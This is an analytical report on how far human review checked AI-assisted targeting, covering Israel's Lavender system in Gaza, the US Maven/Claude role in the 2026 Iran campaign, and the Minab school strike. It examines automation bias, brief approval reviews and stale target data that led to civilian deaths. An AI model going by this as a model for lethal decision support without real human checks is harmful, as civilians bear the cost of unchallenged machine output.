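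Hamas's estimated size is another reason to doubt that 90 per cent of the people on the longest list were real operatives. That would be 33,300 people, while +972 Magazine reported that Israel put Hamas's membership in Gaza at about 30,000. Lavender also looked for members of the smaller group Palestinian Islamic Jihad, so 33,300 is possible, but only if it had identified most of the members of both organisations.

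B. still defended the method. He said that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that everyone in the room, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. This is a serious argument, because angry and grieving analysts also make mistakes. Testing it would require the error rate of analysts who built cases by hand in the same weeks, which nobody has published. The argument also supports using the machine's score alongside a human check. B. said that officers made fuller checks at first but dropped them because the system kept "getting it right", which is how one would expect automation bias to develop.

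### The limits on civilian deaths

B. said that after the check on a man's identity, permission to bomb was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". People who quote his 20-second figure often omit this condition.

One officer said the army permitted up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and another said up to 15. B. said the limit was 15 in the first week, fell to five, and later rose again. The army several times authorised more than 100 civilian deaths in a strike on a senior commander. One source said it accepted about 300 in the strike on Ayman Nofal, a Hamas brigade commander, on 17 October 2023. By comparison, a US general who helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State said he needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, and that the usual limit for a strike on a low-level commander was zero.

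These limits sometimes stopped attacks. B. said that when the limit fell to five, it became "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could not bomb a house with the whole family at home. This is the clearest example in the testimony of a rule that made officers refuse targets, and it worked because commanders had set the limit low enough to rule out such strikes.

But it depended on an accurate count of the people in the house. In earlier wars, intelligence staff had spent a long time verifying that count. Now, Abraham was told, a program took the number of pre-war residents and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half had left, the program counted five people in a house that had ten residents before the war.

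That may be a fair average for a street, but it can be badly wrong for a single house. If ten houses have ten residents each and five of the families flee, the program counts five people in every house, when half the houses hold ten and half hold none. Where's Daddy? makes the problem worse because it sends an alert when the target is at home. A man who still sleeps in his own house is more likely to have a family that stayed, so the strikes would tend to fall on the full houses. Families who had fled from elsewhere and taken shelter in these houses would add to the error. One officer recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it.

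Officers in the earlier Gospel investigation had sounded much more certain. "We know exactly how much collateral damage there is in every home," one said. He may have meant the number in the file, which gave an exact figure regardless of how the program had produced it.

In some cases there was plenty of time for another check. One source described a target who was at home at 8 p.m. The air force bombed the building seven hours later, at 3 a.m., without confirming that he was still there. He had left with his family, and two other families with children were inside. Nothing in this account suggests that the enemy had forced a quick decision.

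### The Israeli military's account

The IDF published the full reply that it sent to the Guardian, which had early access to Abraham's Lavender findings. It makes the following points:

- The IDF does not use AI that identifies "terrorist operatives" or tries to predict whether a person is one. Its information systems are tools for analysts.
- The system in question is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". It is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack.
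- Analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's own further restrictions.
- Members of an organised armed group are lawful targets. The IDF's legal policy on this did not change during the war.
- For each target, commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm individually, using the information they have at the time. They do not make these assessments by category, and they do not strike when the expected harm would be excessive.
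- Unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries. Aircraft systems calculate the release point to make them precise, and a clear majority of the munitions used in strikes are guided.
- The IDF investigates exceptional incidents, and "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

It also accuses Hamas of placing fighters and equipment among civilians, including in hospitals and schools. Abraham's six sources agreed to some degree, but said the army routinely chose to bomb men at home when there was no military activity in the house.

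A separate IDF document on data technologies in intelligence work describes the written procedure. A trained and authorised analyst must identify the target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. The regulations do not allow any technology to make that decision in place of a human.

The fullest defence by a lawyer comes from Tal Mimran, an Israeli legal scholar who has served in the reserves as an operational legal adviser to the head of the IDF's Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza. He writes in the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists' *JUSTICE* (2026) that the IDF uses these systems only to gather intelligence, at an early stage of targeting. He says other staff later corroborate the intelligence and oversee how it was evaluated, and legal advisers then verify the factual assertions and the lawfulness of the attack. He adds that commanders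 treat sensor data, the times of images and intercepted messages as a starting point and apply their own judgment. Mimran accepts that a rapid flow of suggestions can be seen as falling short of the duty to take precautions, but says the IDF's procedures deal with this.

Mimran and Dahan (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield*, had made a similar case during the war. As Elliott summarises it, recommendations go to a "target room", where lawyers and more senior intelligence officers analyse them and sometimes send them back rejected. Mimran knows the process from inside, so his account is valuable but not disinterested. Neither he nor the IDF seems to have given a rejection rate, which would have strengthened his case considerably.

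### Where the accounts conflict

The IDF's denial that it tries to predict who is a militant seems to contradict what one of its officers said before the war. In February 2023 the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre, identified only as "Colonel Yoav", gave a private lecture at Tel Aviv University, footage of which Abraham later obtained. Yoav described software that compares people with lists of known militants and said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch, which studied the presentation, believes he was describing Lavender or another tool built on the same technology. The denial could still be true if the IDF had since stopped using the software, or if it does not regard such a ranking as a prediction. Yoav also said that "people of flesh and blood" make the decisions, so his lecture supports Abraham's account of how the software works as well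 as the IDF's account of how officers were supposed to use it.

The IDF described a rule requiring independent examination, while the officers described what they did. These accounts could both be accurate if officers ignored the rule, but Abraham's sources also said that the army had approved the lists and told them to treat Lavender's choice almost as an order. If that is right, somebody with authority had suspended the rule for junior targets. Elliott notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second review.

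The IDF's claim that its legal policy did not change is easier to reconcile with the testimony. Junior fighters may have been lawful targets all along, and the new decision was to hunt them at home. But the testimony contradicts the IDF on civilian harm. The IDF says commanders weighed each strike individually, while two officers described a fixed allowance for a whole class of people. A., who worked in a target operation room, said the army's international law department had given "sweeping approval" for the high numbers. This would mean lawyers reviewed the allowance once and officers then applied it to houses no lawyer had looked at. Mimran's later stage of legal review would have taken place, but not for each target.

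Elliott tries to reconcile the two sides by suggesting that the IDF built these tools to help analysts, as it says, but that officers began to treat the output as validation in the shock after 7 October. As evidence, he cites the pace of the bombing. The IDF said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Mimran estimates that Southern Command had at most about 50 lawyers. From this, Elliott guesses that ten were reviewing targets at any one time, and he finds it implausible that they could have reviewed so many diligently.

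By his own numbers, each lawyer had about 17 minutes per target, if every target went to exactly one lawyer. That is short for checking a house and everyone in it, but 50 times as long as B.'s 20 seconds. Those 100 hours also ended more than a week before the army reportedly approved the sweeping use of Lavender. The tempo is therefore better evidence about the Gospel and the targets prepared before the war than about Lavender.

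In a comment beneath Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that armed forces do not need a lawyer to review every target file, that they often can't arrange it in large-scale combat, and that unnamed sources deserve extreme caution. He added that he had taken part in thousands of these reviews, and that his concerns had several times prevented a mistake that would undoubtedly have killed civilians. His experience suggests that forces that skip the review can miss such mistakes, even if the law does not require it. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops inside Gaza on 8 October, so it is hard to believe that most of those targets were too urgent for a fuller check.

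Abraham's sources also disagree about timing. E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions. Another source said that a few weeks later, when Israeli brigades had entered Gaza, the tracking list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked. The approval itself supposedly came after about two weeks. If E. is closer to the truth, the 20-second review applied to far fewer strikes than the figure of 37,000 suggests. Abraham reports that all this had ended by April 2024, partly because of American pressure. An IDF description of its procedures from that time or later could therefore be accurate for when it was written but wrong about October and November 2023.

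Reviewers' skill and authority are harder to judge from the testimony than the time they had. Ynetnews reports that Israeli intelligence sidelined experts in Arabic in its shift to AI, and that critics of the shift lost their posts. An analyst who cannot understand an intercepted call would struggle to overrule software that has flagged the caller, and one who has seen critics dismissed has a reason not to try. But one officer told Abraham that he once added about 1,200 people to the tracking system "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. He had wide authority to add targets, and nobody above him seems to have reviewed the decision.

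### Disclosures since 2025

In 2025 the IDF told the Associated Press that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy", according to The Jerusalem Post. It had earlier told the Washington Post that the tools had minimised collateral damage, the NZ Herald reported. Neither report gives figures that would let a reader check these claims.

+972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* cites an internal Israeli intelligence database that it says indicates 83 per cent of the dead in Gaza were civilians. That figure covers the whole war, including people killed in strikes that did not involve Lavender and people killed beside a correctly identified militant under whatever limit on civilian deaths was in force, so it doesn't measure Lavender's error rate.

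After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, reported that the Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded material on candidates that analysts had examined and rejected. Developers could have used that material to train the system to recognize wrong targets, and investigators could have used it to count how often analysts rejected a candidate. It is not publicly known whether the IDF has kept such records since, and no official inquiry appears to have published a finding on how its officers reviewed the machine's targets in this war.

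## The US air campaign against Iran in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military calls its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. The CNN reporter Lyngaas writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the military has used AI more in this war than in any before. The best evidence about Gaza comes from officers who described their own reviews. No American reviewer seems to have done the same for Iran, so most of the public argument relies on inferring from the number of targets how much thought reviewers could have given each one.

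### The pace of the strikes

An estimated 900 strikes, including Israeli ones, hit Iran in the first 12 hours, according to The New Arab's *How AI is transforming how the war on Iran is being fought* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) cited Pentagon officials as saying that US forces alone struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Later totals come from US Central Command (CENTCOM) fact sheets covering the first 13 days (*Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days*, 2026), the first 29 days, and the period to 6 April.

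| Period | US targets struck by the end of it | Targets per day in the period |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Days 2 to 13 | About 6,000 | About 420 |
| Days 14 to 29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The daily rates are rough because Central Command rounded its totals, but the first day was clearly exceptional. The 13,000 figure also excludes later strikes. US forces struck Iran on 13 consecutive nights in July, according to Singh's *US military says it completed 13th consecutive night of strikes on Iran* (2026). They resumed around the start of September after a month's pause, according to ABC30's *US says it's hitting targets in Iran as hostilities flare again* (2026).

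According to Airwars, the United States and Israel declared more targets hit in the first 100 hours of the campaign than the US-led coalition had in its first six months against the Islamic State. The closest recent match it found was Israel's bombing of Lebanon in September 2024, with more than 1,600 declared targets on the first day and far fewer after that. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven, but it doesn't explain how it arrived at the earlier limit.

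### What Maven is reported to have done

The firmest official statement about Maven's role is a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief. He credited AI with helping US forces hit 2,000 separate targets with more than 2,000 munitions in four days, according to *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* in Task & Purpose, which confirmed that the declaration is authentic. Brian Hudson writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy in Focus, 2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. His source is a Reuters report of 20 March, but the total was still well short of 13,500 then. "Supported" could mean that Maven found the target or only that it carried the order to a missile crew, since staff use the same system for both.

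According to Responsible Statecraft, the Washington Post reported that in the run-up to the first attack, Maven proposed "hundreds" of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. People sometimes confuse these with the 1,000 targets struck on the first day. If both figures are right, some of the 1,000 probably came from elsewhere, such as lists analysts had built earlier. Nobody has said how many of the proposed targets US forces struck.

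Maven's standing in the Pentagon rose during the bombing. On 9 March, the tenth day of the war, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg wrote in a memo that it would become a program of record, an approved purchase with its own place in the budget. CSIS reports that he gave Stanley's office 30 days to take over oversight of Maven, and that he wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan for linking its forces' sensors, weapons and command systems. The 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network. Feinberg wrote the memo before anyone could have studied how well reviewers had coped with the campaign, and while investigators were still examining a first-day strike on a school in Minab.

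### The conflicting accounts of Claude's role

News organisations disagree about what Claude, the language model inside Maven, contributed. Several of them give it a direct part in finding targets:

- The Washington Post described the system that proposed and ranked the hundreds of targets as Maven "powered by Claude".
- The Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios", in a passage quoted by Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*
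- CNN had "multiple sources familiar with US operations", who told Lyngaas that tools like Claude sifted the data and flagged potential targets for commanders.
- Klare writes that commanders can use Maven and Claude together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance. He doesn't say who told him this.

The New York Times (2026) describes a smaller role for Claude. It reported on 11 March that the model "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The article draws on anonymous officials and people briefed on the school investigation, but it doesn't attribute this statement to any of them. In The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer, calls Claude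 an additional "reasoning layer" within Maven, which is consistent with either account.

The two versions may be closer than they look. In US doctrine, a place becomes a target only after staff have developed and validated it, so the same ranked list of coordinates could be "targets" to a journalist and "points of interest" to an intelligence officer. The XVIII Airborne Corps had used "points of interest" for the Russian positions it shared with Ukraine. For human review, the label matters less than how much work people did between Claude's output and the strike. Analysts may have used the output to choose where to look, then built a case for each target from the original images and intercepts. Or they may have received a ranked list and checked only that each entry was plausible, in which case Claude's output also determined which places they never considered. None of the accounts gives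 enough detail to tell which happened.

A third account credits a different model, Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanley made his declaration for a lawsuit in which the civil rights organisation NAACP is challenging the gas turbines that power data centres for xAI. Government lawyers filed the declaration on 15 June and argued that the suit threatened military operations, according to C4ISRNET's *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026). Stanley praised the "greatly increased operational efficiency made possible by the Grok Gov Model", a version of Grok that he said was already running inside Maven. The headline of eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* links Grok to the strikes, but in the passages the article quotes, Stanley credits the strikes to Maven and doesn't say when Grok was added.

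Claude is more likely than Grok to have been the model used in the first four days. CSIS wrote in the spring that Anthropic had powered Maven's language-model functions up to then, and Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, said that the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor". The government also had a reason in this lawsuit to make Grok sound important. No official seems to have said on the record what any language model did with any particular target. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) found the use of Maven itself unclear.

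### Admiral Cooper's position and the critics' answer

Speaking for the military in a video on 11 March, Admiral Brad Cooper said that AI turns hours of work into seconds, but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", what not to shoot and when. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no AI system. At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he added that humans are "always in the loop", according to IANS's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later told a Senate committee that "AI is not making lethal decisions".

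Cooper did not say which work now takes seconds, and his claim is worrying only if that work includes checking targets. In one case Brennan mentions, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat warnings to aircrews in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes. Faster warnings protect the crews and do not shorten the review of targets. General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff had left a lot of information "on the floor" because there were too few analysts to process it. If software now processes that material, a reviewer may know more about a target than before.

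The critics mostly accept that a person approves each strike, but doubt how much that person can do. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, who said that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. Hudson argues that someone who sees only the final recommendation, can't inspect the data behind it and has seconds to decide is not exercising independent judgment. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House fears that approval could become "a mere formality" if people come to rely on the machine.

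These fears are reasonable, but neither Feldstein nor Hudson gives a measured review time from Iran. Hudson's description, which is conditional, would be damning if it matched what US reviewers saw on their screens, but he offers no evidence that it did.

Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that in his experience civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". AI that copies the military's existing tasks can make that error faster, he told O'Connor, and the biggest risk is that nobody checks its answer afterwards. Even a reviewer with an hour to spare will approve a wrong target if they share the assumption that put it on the list.

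### From the pace of strikes to the time for review

Nine hundred strikes in 12 hours is one every 48 seconds. Like the 3.6 seconds per decision implied by the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, this is an average interval, not the time spent reviewing each target. It also combines strikes by two militaries, each with its own people approving targets. For US forces alone, 1,000 targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds.

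General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that the opening strikes followed "months, and in some cases, years, of deliberate planning", according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that even a routine day of air sorties takes 72 hours to plan. The New York Times reports that dozens or even hundreds of analysts from two intelligence agencies work at the military's commands and help develop targets.

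The rate of strikes on the first day doesn't show how long people spent reviewing each target. Suppose 100 people spent a combined ten hours on each of 1,000 targets. Working eight hours a day, they would complete those 10,000 hours in 12 and a half days. They could finish in early February, and aircraft and missiles could still hit one target every 86 seconds on 28 February. If software instead proposed all 1,000 targets on the morning of the attack and one officer approved them in turn, he would have at most 86 seconds for each, but the strike rate could be the same. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the tempo of the first day as "unachievable by humans alone". That may be true of coordinating so many strikes at once, but it doesn't follow for choosing the targets.

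Years of planning don't guarantee a good review either, because even a thorough target file can be wrong by the time a pilot uses it. Intelligence officers are supposed to check older target data against recent imagery, but The New York Times reports that in the opening days of a war they sometimes don't.

On 8 April Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic targets, which US forces "immediately addressed", according to The Free Press Journal's *US hits over 13,000 targets, 13 American troops killed in Iran war*. Dynamic targets are those that turn up during the fighting. Staff may already have had files on some of them, but many cannot have been studied for months. Over 38 days, 4,000 targets is about 105 a day, or one every 14 minutes. A single team handling them one at a time would have that long for each, while ten teams working in parallel would have more than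 two hours.

That pace is much slower than the one in the headlines, and about a tenth of the more than 1,000 dynamic targets a day that General Michael Kurilla, Cooper's predecessor, said the command's system could handle. On an average day, Central Command may have had time for proper checks. But an average doesn't show the busiest hours, when several launchers appear at once and each may drive off in minutes, and Caine's "immediately" suggests that staff used little of the time they had.

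It is harder to tell when the rest of the later targets were chosen. On 11 March, with about 5,500 targets struck, President Trump reportedly said there was "practically nothing left to target". US forces struck some 7,500 more by 6 April. Even if all 4,000 dynamic targets were among these, about 3,500 were planned. Trump may have been wrong about how many targets were left on the list. If he was right, staff added targets during the war and had days or weeks to examine them, compared with months for the first ones. Klare writes that Maven can process the damage reports after an attack and produce a new target list within minutes, but it is not known how long people then spent on such a list.

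By July, Cooper was telling officials in Washington that the list was mostly exhausted, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites. One officer said that in Gaza, the army lowered Lavender's cut-off score on days when it ran short of targets. Nothing public suggests that US staff similarly relaxed their standards, but an investigator should look for evidence of it in this period.

### The records that would settle it

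Central Command could answer most of this from its own files, if it kept them. For each target, an investigator would need to know when it was first listed, whether a person or a program listed it, the date of the newest image or report in its file, and when it was approved and struck. The time between nomination and approval gives only an upper limit on review time, because a file can sit unopened for a week. A log of who opened the file, for how long, and which of the original images or intercepts they looked at would give a much closer estimate. A random sample of a few hundred of the 13,000 files, with planned and dynamic targets counted separately, would give a fair idea of the usual review.

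The number of Maven's recommendations that reviewers rejected in Iran is not public. Central Command's fact sheets give the number of targets struck, but calculating a rejection rate also requires the number Maven recommended. Thirteen thousand strikes could result from reviewers rejecting half of 26,000 recommendations or almost none of 13,100.

Congress also lacked a clear picture of human review, at least early in the war. Representative Rob Wittman, a Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said a human is always in the loop. But the committee's Republican chairman, Mike Rogers, said he didn't have enough detail to know whether a person always approves a strike, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. "I'm not looking for detail like that," he added. Adam Smith, the committee's senior Democrat, said he would push for classified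 briefings. No review times or rejection figures from any such briefings have become public.

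## The strike on the Minab school

Central Command has published little about how its staff reviewed the 13,000 targets in Iran, but officials have told reporters a good deal about one of them. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The building had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and the US military's target database still classed it as military. The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not released its findings. The officials who have described the case, nearly all anonymously, agree that the data was out of date but disagree about why nobody caught the error.

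### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images show roughly when the building was separated from the base. The New York Times found that it was fenced off at some point between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post, in an analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dated the wall to 2015 and the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. In later images, the watchtowers are gone, the building has three public entrances, a sports field is painted on the asphalt, and the walls are blue and pink.

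Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood fewer than 100 yards from the Guard's naval installation. The Associated Press's July reconstruction, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, places both inside the same walled compound. An analyst who looked only at the outer wall could therefore have mistaken the whole compound for one base.

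In 2019 a US intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Los Angeles Times uncovered this, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises its report. The newspaper refers to changes at the site, but a US official told the Associated Press that the analyst had identified the building as a school. If so, the building should have come off the target list, whereas a new wall would only have given colleagues a reason to look again.

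In a letter to the defense secretary on 24 July, the Democratic senator Tim Kaine (2026) asked why the school stayed on the list for years "after American intelligence warned that it should be removed". The press accounts report only a note in a separate tool, which is hardly a warning if the people choosing targets never see it.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of its information by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees both, had historically given Iran's navy less attention than China, North Korea or Iran's missiles, according to The New York Times. An entry for a naval site in Minab was therefore more likely than most to become outdated.

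The Decoder mentions several reviews of the building, after which nobody updated the database, and Kaine writes that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target". These reviews may have made matters worse, because a planner who saw that colleagues had confirmed the target several times would have had reason to trust their judgment, even if they had all relied on the same old material.

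The Defense Intelligence Agency passed the site to Central Command with a code that marked it as a military target, and officers there used the agency's data to set the coordinates. The compound was probably on a list of deliberate targets that the United States had compiled over decades, according to Albergotti's Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). Bloomberg later reported that the school site was among those Maven recommended for the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Both accounts can be true if Maven worked from the existing list, in which case the software helped move an old entry into the opening attack but did not discover the target.

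The approval is the least documented step. Albergotti writes that human reviewers would have looked over the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. No public account identifies who approved this target or what information they had.

### The strike and the death toll

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. At about 9:40 a.m. the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to ask them to collect their children. At 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing, according to the Associated Press. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived with injuries, told Airwars (2026) that the first missile hit the school steps at around 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. Many parents had not yet arrived when the missiles hit. A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted two cruise missiles,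 but Iran's Education Ministry reported three attacks, and the Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit the school.

The best-supported death toll is 157. Airwars identified that many people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, in an assessment last updated on 8 October. The UN mission gave the same two figures. Airwars also counted at least 95 injured.

Its upper estimate for the dead is 168, the number Iranian state media reported in the first days. Other Iranian officials had said at least 175. In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official count from 168 to 156, which includes a six-month-old fetus. His revision is fairly credible because the higher number was more useful to his government. Iran's football team arrived at the World Cup that summer wearing pins marked "#168".

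### How the explanation changed from March to September

The first reports blamed the data, while later ones put more of the blame on the people and software that handled it. In early July CNN reported that officials had ignored warnings, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In September Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unreleased review. Калинин (2026) summarised Bloomberg's account in *Удар США по школе в Иране* for the Ukrainian magazine Focus.

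| Date | Who gave the account | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Officials and others briefed on the preliminary inquiry, in The New York Times | Central Command used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency; new technology was an unlikely cause |
| 18 March | Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, in Albergotti | Analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school; AI would probably not have made this error |
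| Early July | Three sources who spoke to CNN, in The New Arab | Officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for "expediency" |
| September | People involved in the internal review who spoke to Bloomberg, in Калинин and EconoTimes | Old images and a wrong label, staff cuts, and too much trust in Maven |

All four accounts cite old or incomplete intelligence. Reuters (2026) also cited two sources on 11 March who said outdated targeting data might be the cause. Several of these anonymous sources were probably describing the same investigation at different stages, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same finding from separate inquiries would be. But anyone can confirm the central fact from satellite images, which show a school where the US database listed a military site.

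The accounts differ most on AI. Officials told The New York Times 11 days after the strike that new technology was an unlikely cause, but investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. A week later, Albergotti argued that software could have prevented the error. An internet search or a closer look at the images might have revealed the school, and Reuters had found it in a scan of Iranian business listings. This is a good argument for using software to check targets, but it doesn't establish what the software already in use had contributed.

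The two summaries of Bloomberg's report describe the reliance on Maven differently. Some Central Command staff placed too much confidence in Maven's recommendations, according to EconoTimes, while some expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to Калинин. A reviewer who trusts the recommendations accepts a site because Maven proposed it, but one who expects Maven to detect old intelligence accepts it because no warning has appeared, and may not realise that he is relying on the machine.

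### Whether the data, the machine or the review failed

The argument over Minab often runs together three claims: that the data was wrong, that the machine was wrong, and that human review failed.

The evidence that the data was wrong is strong, but "outdated data" could refer to the images or to the building's label. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the wall and the separate entrances had been there for at least three years. If the report is right, even the old images showed a building cut off from the base, and the label was more out of date than the images. Newer images would have helped, but so would rechecking the old ones without assuming that the label was correct.

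Whether Maven was wrong depends on what it was supposed to do. If it was meant to recommend sites that the database classed as military, it worked correctly, and the error was in the database entry. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike, according to Калинин. But Maven combines many sources, and some of them may have contained evidence against that classification. Nobody has said publicly whether those sources included the analyst's 2019 note or a recent image of the playground.

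None of these accounts describes an error in image recognition, such as Maven mistaking one object for another. No one with knowledge of the investigation has publicly tied Claude to this target.

The US military had made a similar mistake before it had any such software. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. The resulting airstrike killed three people. Military planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site, according to The New York Times. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

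This history supports an argument published by Lawfare, which covers national security law, that the problem at Minab was a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Still, adding Maven to a flawed process can change how often errors get through. Bloomberg reported, according to EconoTimes, that Maven cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. Some of the time saved may have been drudgery that protected nobody, but some may have been when an officer would have opened a file and noticed the date on a photograph.

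Human review plainly failed, since an open school passed every check. It is harder to work out which reviewers had a fair chance of noticing that the target was a school.

### What each reviewer could have caught

The analysts who revalidated the site had the most time, because they worked before the war and the target was a fixed building. To catch the mistake, they needed to compare images from before and after 2016 and be willing to doubt the label. Access to the 2019 note would have made this easier, but they could have caught the mistake without it, because the changes had been visible from above for about a decade.

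Officers at Central Command had less time but a clear duty to check old target data against recent images. If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 first-day targets would require about 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for each of 20 analysts. Some sites would take much longer, but a building with a painted sports field and its own public entrances shouldn't. On these assumptions, analysts could have done the checks in the last day or two before the attack.

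The people who reviewed the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike may have had the wrong material. Albergotti writes that reviewers who noticed an anomaly would normally send the target to computer vision, which can compare images pixel by pixel. It is unclear whether anyone requested this for Minab. The weakness of this procedure is that the tool best suited to finding a change is used only after a person has noticed something odd. Albergotti adds that without an older image beside the current one, a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

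Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked the wider intelligence community to vet them, according to The Decoder. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. But US doctrine recommends the vetting mainly for targets that already look doubtful. The agencies that could have corrected a wrong label might therefore never review a building firmly labelled as a military facility.

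Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the first director of Project Maven, told the newspaper that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also said that the targeting career field had declined over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 it was already hard to find people for these jobs. An inexperienced analyst may not know what to look for, even with ten minutes and two good photographs.

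Checking the no-strike list could also have alerted staff to the school. Even if the target had been only the nearby naval buildings, staff should have counted a school less than 100 yards away when estimating civilian harm. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the list was well known there to be out of date, and that cuts to the office had stopped its work on updating it. According to Калинин, Bloomberg reported that Central Command's civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one and that nobody from the team checked the Minab site. NPR (2026) had also heard that only one staffer remained, but cautioned that it could not call the strike a direct result of the cuts.

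A legal adviser faced a more difficult task, because the law of war gave little ground for objection if the file described a Revolutionary Guard facility. The adviser could have helped by asking factual questions, such as how old the newest image was and who had last checked it. Albergotti reports that military lawyers scrutinise the target list, but it is not public whether any lawyer asked these questions about the school.

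The commander was the last to see the target, probably as one of hundreds. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said on 23 October that he believed AI had helped with the targeting but that a person had made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment. It is probably correct, and Bloomberg's reporting doesn't contradict it. But the person with the authority to stop the strike may have had no reason to do so if the file called the school a military facility.

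According to The New Arab, the three sources in CNN's report said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had built-in alerts about outdated intelligence, and that officials ignored repeated warnings to verify it again. If so, reviewers could have caught the error by following the alerts. This conflicts with Albergotti's picture of reviewers who had little reason to doubt the target.

It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that staff expected Maven to find old intelligence by itself. Perhaps the alerts appeared in another program, or so often that people stopped reading them. Knowing how many other first-day targets had the same warning would help explain what happened. If only a few dozen had one, there was time to check them all, but if most did, checking them properly might have meant postponing part of the attack, and "expediency" may have meant keeping to the planned date.

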